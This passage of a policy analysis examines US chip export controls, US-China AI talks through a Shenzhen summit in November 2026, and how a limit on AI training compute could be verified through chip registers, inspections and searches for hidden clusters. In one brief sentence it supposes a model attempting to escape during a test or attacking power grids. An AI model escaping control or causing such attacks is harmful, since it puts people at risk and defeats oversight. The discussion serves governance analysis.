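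Small breaches also matter less in a trade deal than in an agreement to limit AI compute. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its commitment on soybeans but falling short on other farm products, and the two governments extended the truce anyway. China can make up missing purchases the following year, but if it secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, paying a penalty later wouldn't remove what its engineers had learned.

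Officials have also kept the subjects separate. The US trade representative said that chip controls didn't come up at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Stan. September's summit in Washington covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, coal sales, farm trade and plans for communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Neither side presented the AI plans as being in exchange for anything else.

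This is a problem for the leverage claim. If Washington relaxes its controls in return for magnets, soybeans or a 25% fee, it has less left to offer for a limit on AI, unless it tightens them again first. The "maximum pressure" that McGuire recommends could also lead Beijing to cut off rare earths again. In 2025, the threat of a cutoff was enough to make Washington suspend a rule.

### How much computing power each country can make

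Most public estimates put American production far ahead of China's. The estimates use different chips as units, so the table below converts them to H200s. One B300, a recent Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 H200s, which is roughly the ratio of their speeds without accounting for memory and networking. An H100 counts as one H200 because the two calculate at the same speed.

| | Estimate in H200-equivalents | Source |
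|---|---|---|
| US production, 2026 | 17 million | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith |
| Huawei's production, 2026 | 155,000 to 400,000 | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith |
| All Chinese production, 2026 | About 400,000 | Implied by McGuire |
| All Chinese production, 2026 | Less than 450,000 | Implied by CNAS |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Independent analysis, cited by Feith |
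| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | AsiaOne |

The American figure presumably includes chips that US companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan, and many of them will go to customers in other countries. The figure is still about 40 to 110 times Huawei's output. Feith's middle estimate for smuggling is 660,000 chips, about a third of China's total computing power. That would put China's total at around 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, much less than American companies make in a year.

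If these estimates are right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the chips Chinese factories will produce in 2026. Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power for the sake of its independence or its negotiating position.

Individual Chinese chips are also weaker. Feith says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and cites McGuire's forecast that the gap will keep growing. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. According to Fudan, Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. This is compatible with Chinese chips being weaker, because the figure counts chips rather than computing power and covers only China, where US rules had partly closed the market to foreign suppliers.

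Many of these numbers come from people who want tighter controls, including McGuire and Feith. Smuggling is also very hard to measure, as the range of estimates shows. But even if Chinese production were several times higher than they think, it would still be a small fraction of the American total.

### Does Beijing still want relief?

Some analysts think China no longer urgently wants the controls lifted. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) suggests this is partly why chip controls were absent from the May summit, as China speeds up its drive for self-sufficiency. Yang goes further and argues that the direction of Chinese policy no longer depends on whether Washington tightens or loosens its rules.

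Tang and Tran expect China to use H200s temporarily while its own production grows. They warn that each new American condition gives China another reason to rely on its own chips, which shortens the period in which the controls give Washington any influence. The Fudan researchers' objections to the H200 terms are an example.

Feith argues that China is falling further behind. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a lack of advanced chips is their main constraint, and smugglers wouldn't take such risks for chips that nobody needed. He also rejects the idea that controls cause self-sufficiency. China came to dominate or became self-sufficient in solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable US restrictions, and its push for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. This is a good reply to the part of the foreclosure claim that blames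 the controls for China's chip industry, although the controls may still have made the push for self-reliance more urgent.

Feith has stronger evidence on how many chips China has, but MLex and Yang are more convincing about what its government will do to get more. A country can be badly short of chips and still refuse to depend on a rival for them. Such a refusal probably explains the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, though Beijing may instead be holding out for something better.

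How long the shortage lasts will depend partly on China's supply of chipmaking machines. Feith says China still buys enormous quantities of them from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. If those purchases let Chinese factories expand quickly, the production estimates for 2026 will soon be out of date.

### What this means for an offer of chips

The same offer of chips may win fewer concessions from China each year. McGuire estimates that 1 million H200s would have increased China's new computing power in 2026 by 250%. If Chinese output doubled every year, the same shipment would add 125% in 2027 and about 60% in 2028. The H200 is also ageing, and Tang and Tran note that US data centres are already retiring it.

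Washington could keep the offer attractive by including newer chips. McGuire calculated that applying the 50% rule to Blackwell chips in 2027 could allow 2.5 million GB300s into China, which would increase the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000%. Beijing might find that offer much harder to refuse, but Washington would be giving up far more of its lead. This strengthens the argument of Americans who want to trade the controls soon, while an older chip still has some value. But if Feith is right that the gap is widening, access to the newest chips will become more valuable to China, and waiting could make sense.

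The shortage also affects which limits China would accept. It would have good reason to refuse a cap that froze each country's computing power near its current level, because that would make its lag permanent. A high, equal ceiling, however, would restrict only American companies for some time. If each country could hold up to 20 million H100s, China, starting from about 2 million and adding 400,000 a year, would need 45 years to reach the ceiling, or about 13 years if it also imported 1 million H200s annually. Chinese factories will surely increase their output, which would shorten these times. Beijing might sign such an agreement without getting any chips in return, but Washington would have little reason to offer it.

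## Official AI talks from Geneva 2024 to Shenzhen 2026

The US and Chinese governments have officially discussed AI only a handful of times, and they haven't mentioned a compute cap, a training-run limit or inspections in their published accounts. The talks are still the most direct evidence of how China behaves when Washington changes the chip controls. In the clearest case, in November 2026, the two presidents met three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI.

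### The controls and the talks side by side

| Date | US chip controls | Official AI contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tightened: the October rule takes effect | Biden and Xi meet in California | Agreement to hold AI talks |
| April–May 2024 | Little change: corrections to existing rules | Geneva talks | No published commitments and no second round |
| November–December 2024 | Tightened: new rules and 140 listings | Biden and Xi meet in Lima, 16 days before the new rules | Humans should control nuclear decisions |
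| January 2025 | Tightened: diffusion rule, later withdrawn | None known | |
| April–August 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed again | None known | |
| November 2025 | Loosened: affiliates rule suspended | None known | |
| January–May 2026 | Loosened: case-by-case review for the H200 | Beijing summit | Agreement to open a dialogue |
| May–September 2026 | Tightened: guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | New York talks and Washington summit | SI Dialogue and incident channel |
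| November 2026 | Tightened: remote-access rule | Shenzhen meeting, three days later | Humans in military AI decisions, by Bessent's account |

The timing of the talks doesn't closely follow the supply of chips. China agreed to the first round in the same week that a tighter rule took effect. During the longest gap, from November 2024 to May 2026, Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again. It then suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025, according to *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If China's willingness to talk depended mainly on chips, the dialogue should have resumed sooner, unless the Trump administration didn't want it.

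### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California on 15 November 2023. The stricter chip rule took effect two days later, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Beijing had known about the rule for a month but still agreed to the talks. Washington made only minor changes before the talks began, such as when BIS (2024) corrected errors in the chip rules and clarified some of their terms in April 2024.

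The United States sent technology officials, led by the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, according to Asia Society. China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with North America and Oceania. Neither government put its arms control officials in charge.

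The Chinese diplomats were responsible for the whole relationship, so they had good reason to raise any dispute in it. According to McGuire, they raised the chip controls, and in its public account of the meeting Beijing also said it had protested American restrictions on Chinese AI. This fits the foreclosure claim only loosely, because China complained about the controls at the talks instead of staying away.

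Asia Society attributes the lack of a second round of talks mainly to the change of US administration in January 2025. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's post continued under the new administration. The channel had depended on general diplomats and White House staff rather than on institutions that could test advanced models or had authority over them, so no agency had a strong reason to keep it going.

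This explains the lack of AI talks in 2025 better than the lack of them in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure, when the same officials could have met again. China may have held back because of the chip controls. But when it suspended nuclear talks in July 2024, it publicly blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, and it doesn't seem to have given a similar public explanation for the lapse in AI talks.

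### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The United States tightened its controls 16 days later. BIS issued two new rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS aimed to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips and supercomputers.

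The Lima agreement shows that China would sign a statement about AI two years into the controls without getting any relief from them. It doesn't show how China reacts to a new restriction, because it came before the new controls. Chinese officials may also have concluded that cooperating on AI safety doesn't lead Washington to hold back on chip controls. That would weaken the leverage claim, since China has little reason to offer safety concessions in exchange for chips if Washington treats the two subjects as unrelated.

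### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments agreed to restart official AI talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had made no matching announcement when Asia Society published its analysis. Asia Society took the silence as an early sign that the US government was less prepared. The silence also fits poorly with the foreclosure claim, which suggests that China would be the more reluctant side.

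Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks probably helped revive the subject. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, a US executive order set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The link between Mythos and the Beijing agreement is inferred from the timing, but such a model would give both governments a reason to talk that was unrelated to chips.

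Washington had also eased its export policy on the H200 in January. This may have improved the mood, but Beijing was rejecting most of those chips, so China seems unlikely to have agreed to the dialogue in exchange for them.

On 31 May, less than two weeks after China's announcement, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that suppliers still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from November 2023, but that the withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left some doubt about it. This was probably the "loophole" that reporters asked China's Commerce Ministry about in June. The ministry responded mildly, and the AI talks went ahead.

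### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators took over the AI talks. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported only that the teams had discussed AI as well as trade. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

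Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily limited to machines far more capable than humans. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. China's one-page statement also mentioned a channel and a November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

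The governments left the most important details open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of a model and it began attacking foreign power grids, Beijing would presumably use the channel. It is much less clear whether an American company would have to report a model's failed attempt to escape during a test. In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

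Bessent and He are trade negotiators who handle tariffs and rare earths as well as AI, so they could trade a concession on AI for one on exports more easily than the Geneva delegations could. There is no public sign that they have tried.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

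The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and for both sides to manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's news report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). So both governments were presenting Shenzhen as a chance to cooperate less than a week before the new chip rule.

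### What the remote-access rule does

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but doesn't treat the renting itself as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The same applies to data centres that serve companies from Macau or from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

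According to Morrison Foerster, several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s in each of two linked centres, neither centre would reach the threshold alone, but their combined total of about 15.8 million units would exceed it. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

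Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report the shipments. The data-centre rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), the United States may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

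BIS states openly in the rule that it wants to hinder Chinese AI training. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as saying that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The rule works a little like a limit on training runs because it restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. But Washington set the limit alone, applied it to only one side and can change it at any time.

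### Why Washington acted just before the summit

BIS filed the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. The timing looks like a deliberate snub, but there is also a domestic explanation. The previous week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Congress was also pressing for tougher controls, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

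BIS normally writes its own rules, but it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one. Bessent's department was therefore running the AI dialogue with China while drafting the new restriction, so the two policies didn't come from rival departments that had failed to coordinate. The Treasury evidently thought it could pursue both in the same week.

Others in Washington had been less confident. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, concern about the relationship had been restraining the chip controls, the reverse of what the foreclosure claim describes.

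### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

China's ministries condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. He welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader, and they talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Bessent said on American television the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

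These are different commitments. A missile defence system that fires without waiting for an operator would break a rule about all military decisions but perhaps not one about launching major operations. Either version covers more than the 2024 statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but is also vaguer. Bessent didn't explain how either government would check that the other was following it. The Chinese readout referred more generally to keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it.

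If Bessent's account is accurate, a new chip restriction three days before the summit did not stop China from agreeing to something on AI. That contradicts the strictest reading of the foreclosure claim, but the case is a weaker test than it first seems. Xi was the host and had good reason to avoid a quarrel, the rule had barely begun to affect Chinese companies, and Beijing may have seen it as Washington's reaction to a scandal at Nvidia. China could also still retaliate or become less cooperative in later technical talks.

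Like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the agreement required China to give up very little. Beijing could accept the agreement and still refuse a compute limit while the United States was denying it chips.

### "Minimum guardrails" and the missing dialogue

Some coverage suggested a larger agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but hadn't defined it precisely.

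What "minimum guardrails" refers to is unclear. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, which doesn't use the phrase, the understanding on military AI included "other safeguards" besides human involvement. "Minimum guardrails" may be another name for these safeguards. Until one of the governments publishes a list of guardrails, the phrase isn't good evidence that they agreed on anything more.

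It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue has met. EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the White House might count the presidents' conversation as the exchange it had promised by November. But that conversation isn't a substitute for a meeting at which specialists compare testing methods. If China postponed such a meeting because of the chip rule, that would be better evidence for the foreclosure claim than anything said in Shenzhen. Outsiders, however, couldn't distinguish that from a postponement caused by a scheduling problem or a dispute over who should attend.

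Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce seem likely to come up there. Neither government has announced plans for an AI agreement at the meeting. The chip rule could also come up, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new chip restrictions to test the improved relationship.

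### What the governments haven't discussed

According to the published record, the two governments have exchanged views on risks, endorsed human control of weapons, agreed to warn each other about incidents and planned to compare testing methods. Neither is reported to have proposed a limit on the other's computing power or on the size of a training run, or to have asked to inspect a data centre. They may have done so in private, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it.

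Even an agreement that required only transparency would go further than the incident channel. Under the channel, Beijing might tell Washington that a model had caused serious damage, but it wouldn't have to give notice of large training runs. Giving that notice is much more sensitive than reporting an accident that other countries might detect anyway.

This limits what can be learned from the talks about either claim. Nobody is known to have asked China for a compute limit, so it hasn't refused one because of the chip controls. It also hasn't offered a limit in return for chips, as the leverage claim suggests it might. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders had been scarce. He didn't suggest that China could get better chips by accepting limits on AI.

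### American resistance to limits

The simplest reason for the missing proposals is that the US government doesn't want international limits on AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

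Kratsios was objecting to global governance, so his words don't completely rule out a bilateral limit, which wouldn't need a world regulator. Trump's objection is more serious, because any limit that affected American companies would threaten the lead he wants to protect. Bessent, who takes a similar view, said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

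Domestic policy also suggests that the administration is unlikely to promise China that it will limit how US companies train their models. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, but it doesn't require them to. Asia Society reports that some people in the industry are uneasy even about this and fear that it will turn into licensing.

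If American reluctance is the main obstacle to a compute agreement, repealing the chip controls wouldn't produce one. The reluctance and the controls have a common source, since an administration that values its lead has reason both to deny China chips and to refuse limits on itself. The two policies would appear together even if neither caused the other, so an observer could easily blame the controls for a failure that would have happened without them.

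### Weak institutions on both sides

Asia Society offers a different explanation, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced AI are not the people with the power to regulate it.

In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. It works with companies under voluntary agreements and can't stop them from releasing a model. In April the White House removed its new head after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff for AI.

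China's Foreign Ministry can represent the country in talks, but it lacks technical staff and doesn't have the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy. No single Chinese agency has the authority to test the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and doesn't test models itself, so it isn't a direct counterpart of the American testing centre. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so an export restriction could also hinder official technical talks, though only with that institution.

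A compute limit would need support from agencies that have had little visible part in the talks. China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, oversees much of the construction of AI data centres. A Chinese negotiator who promised a compute limit would need the commission's support, and probably the industry ministry's. An American negotiator would have a similar problem, because no US agency has clear authority over the size of training runs.

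Even comparing testing methods may be difficult. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety properly without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily interpret that argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. The US benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities is classified, so American officials may not be able to tell their Chinese counterparts what level of ability worries them. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be an easier place to start, because neither government wants such weapons to spread. The US Department of Energy has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024.

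Asia Society expects at least a year or two of work to produce technical channels and modest confidence-building measures, not an arms control treaty. Its explanation fits the collapse of the Geneva channel and the vagueness of the incident channel well. It fits the lack of compute proposals less well, since presidents can propose a limit before they have the staff to carry it out. For example, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating their strategic nuclear weapons before working out how to do it.

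### How much so few events can show

Suppose someone thought before Shenzhen that the strict foreclosure claim was as likely to be true as false. If it were true, a friendly outcome on AI three days after a new chip rule would be surprising, with perhaps a 20% chance. If it were false, the chance might be 80%. These numbers are invented, but with them the meeting should reduce confidence in the claim from 50% to 20%:

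0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Xi's role as host may have made a friendly outcome fairly likely in any case. If the chance was, say, 50% even under strict foreclosure, confidence in that claim falls only to about 38%. A milder version of the claim holds that the controls block only agreements that require China to give something up. Under that version, the meeting was almost as likely to go well as it would have been without any foreclosure. If the chances were 75% with mild foreclosure and 80% with none, confidence in the milder claim falls only from 50% to 48%.

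The earlier meetings add little evidence. Washington has tightened or clarified the controls so often since 2022 that most diplomatic meetings would fall within a year of some new restriction by chance. The meetings also aren't independent, because the dialogue promised in May led to the September agreement, which shaped the November agenda. And both governments choose when to meet, so they may avoid talks when a dispute over chips would be most likely to ruin them.

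The chip controls don't appear to prevent official contact on AI or agreement on general principles. China has accepted both under two American presidents, once within days of a new restriction. The talks don't show whether China would accept a limit on compute, and they give more direct evidence of American than of Chinese reluctance on that subject.

The next few months may be more informative than the summit was. After 17 February 2027, data centres abroad could start turning away Chinese customers, and the rule's cost to companies such as ByteDance should become clearer. If Chinese specialists then attend a working session of the SI Dialogue and share useful testing methods, the foreclosure claim will look weaker. If Beijing cancels the session and cites the rule, the claim will have the kind of evidence it has lacked.

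## What verifying a compute limit would require, and how the controls affect it

Neither government has published a plan for verifying a limit on AI compute, but researchers have worked out much of what it would involve. Their work suggests that the chip controls help inspectors count chips that companies bought legally but make other chips harder to find. Hidden chips matter more under a stricter limit. Five thousand of them could exceed a very strict limit within a week but would need about 16 years to exceed a loose one.

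### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and comment on most of its articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that thinks AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. They want to stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, so their treaty sets very low limits on training.

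| Computation in a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ban would cover training at a scale that Chinese developers have already reached. Developers could keep running existing models but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

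The United States and China would administer the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus. Before a training run in the middle compute band, a developer would show officials its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre.

The draft treaty would also change the chip controls. Members could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, while sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. If China joined, Washington would in effect lift its chip restrictions on China, and the two governments would jointly impose similar ones on countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as an incentive to join, which fits the leverage claim.

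China would get less than this implies. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, so the United States could keep blocking them. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which could leave Huawei permanently behind Nvidia. The United States would have its own objection, since the paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. The paper also says that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

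*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, examines how governments could check a range of possible rules, without recommending a particular limit. It divides the problem into checking what countries have declared and making sure the declarations leave nothing out. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That scope suits a limit of around 10²⁶ FLOP much better than one of 10²⁴, which 5,000 H100s could reach in about six days.

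### Declaring chips and data centres

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register, but many universities and small companies probably would.

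The draft defines an H100-equivalent partly by total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules, so the controls already provide a unit for this register. The draft's threshold of 16 H100s is about 253,000 on this measure, while the remote-access rule of November 2026 starts at 12 million, about 47 times as much. Chip companies already calculate total processing performance for every product they might export.

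Smuggling makes it harder for China to declare its chips honestly. Serial numbers are especially revealing, because Nvidia could match them to the original buyers and US investigators could then trace the resellers. China might agree to report how many chips it has but refuse to list their serial numbers, which would make it harder for inspectors to tell whether the same chips had appeared at two sites.

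Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad wouldn't count towards China's total under the draft, which makes each country register the chips on its own territory. If ByteDance rented 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, for example, Malaysia would be responsible for registering them, and if it hadn't joined the agreement, they might not appear on any register. Counting chips by user would add them to China's total. Washington might prefer that in this case, but the US would then also have to count the chips that American companies use in data centres abroad.

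The remote-access rule could help verify a compute limit, because it forces suppliers to find out whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese customers. It could also drive some of those customers to data-centre operators that check their customers less carefully.

### Confirming the count

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare the results with manufacturers' records. If a company's records showed sales of 1 million chips to treaty members and the registers listed only 940,000, someone would have to explain the missing 60,000. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so a country couldn't account for missing chips just by reporting that they had failed.

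Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would monitor chip production from the factory onwards, which works best when few companies make the chips. They note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. US export licences also create records of who asked to buy the chips and their stated use.

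But sales records can be wrong about who has the chips even when the number sold is correct. TSMC knew how many chips it had made for the shell company that was buying for Huawei, but not where they would end up. Huawei concealed its purchases through that company because of the controls.

Chinese-made chips are a growing gap in these records. American officials can ask Nvidia for its sales figures but can't demand Huawei's. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, where they could learn how many chips each production line makes, how many are defective and which machines are in short supply. Beijing has a strong reason to refuse as long as Washington could use that information to design its next restrictions.

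Separate Chinese production would make chips harder to count even if Beijing had pursued it without the controls. To the extent that the controls have sped up that production, they have made the world's chip supply less concentrated and therefore harder to verify.

### Checking what large clusters are doing

A correct count of a country's chips shows only what it could train. To check compliance with a limit on training runs, inspectors also need to know how the country uses those chips.

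Baker and colleagues describe a way to account for a data centre's computation. The data centre declares every job it ran, and inspectors rerun parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both governments have secured, to check that the results match. The inspectors also estimate the total computation from physical measurements such as electricity use. If the declared jobs add up to less than the estimate, some computation was not declared.

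A data centre running 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors could measure this only to within 10%, the operator could hide about 10²⁴ FLOP a month. That is enough for a run at the draft treaty's limit every month, but a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years. A looser limit is therefore much easier to check with imperfect instruments.

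Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do by requiring slow cables between them. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. This distinction may not last, because developers have been putting more of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is much like running the model for customers.

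None of the technical methods for verifying a compute limit is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade them until engineers make substantial progress, though staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Scher and colleagues propose relying at first on inspectors stationed on site, supported by cameras and other sensors. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

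The controls could hinder verification at this stage because China may need to replace insecure chips. It could buy more secure ones from Nvidia, which would require a US licence, or wait for Huawei to develop them. Washington might also offer China access to such chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how customers use exported chips could replace sweeping bans on whole countries. China would then get chips by accepting monitoring, which is the kind of exchange the leverage claim depends on.

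### Looking for undeclared chips

The hardest task is to show that a country has no large clusters outside the register. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and one with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

At 40% of the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 10,000 undeclared chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so the time they need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is:

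10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

The same calculation gives these times for other clusters and limits:

| Undeclared chips | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

Inspectors would have most of a year to find a cluster of 10,000 chips before it broke a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. That is why the draft requires countries to register even small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with faster, less precise arithmetic.

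Smuggling makes the number of AI chips in China uncertain by far more than 10,000. The lowest and highest estimates of the number smuggled in by the end of 2025 differ by more than 1.3 million. If chips equal to 1% of that difference were in one hidden data centre, they could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months. Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and buyers may have scattered them across many sites, but American negotiators couldn't be sure of that without inspections.

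Beijing would worry about hidden chips too, since the United States has many more places where chips could go unrecorded. If 1% of the computing capacity that US companies were expected to produce in 2026 went unrecorded, the missing 170,000 H200-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 days.

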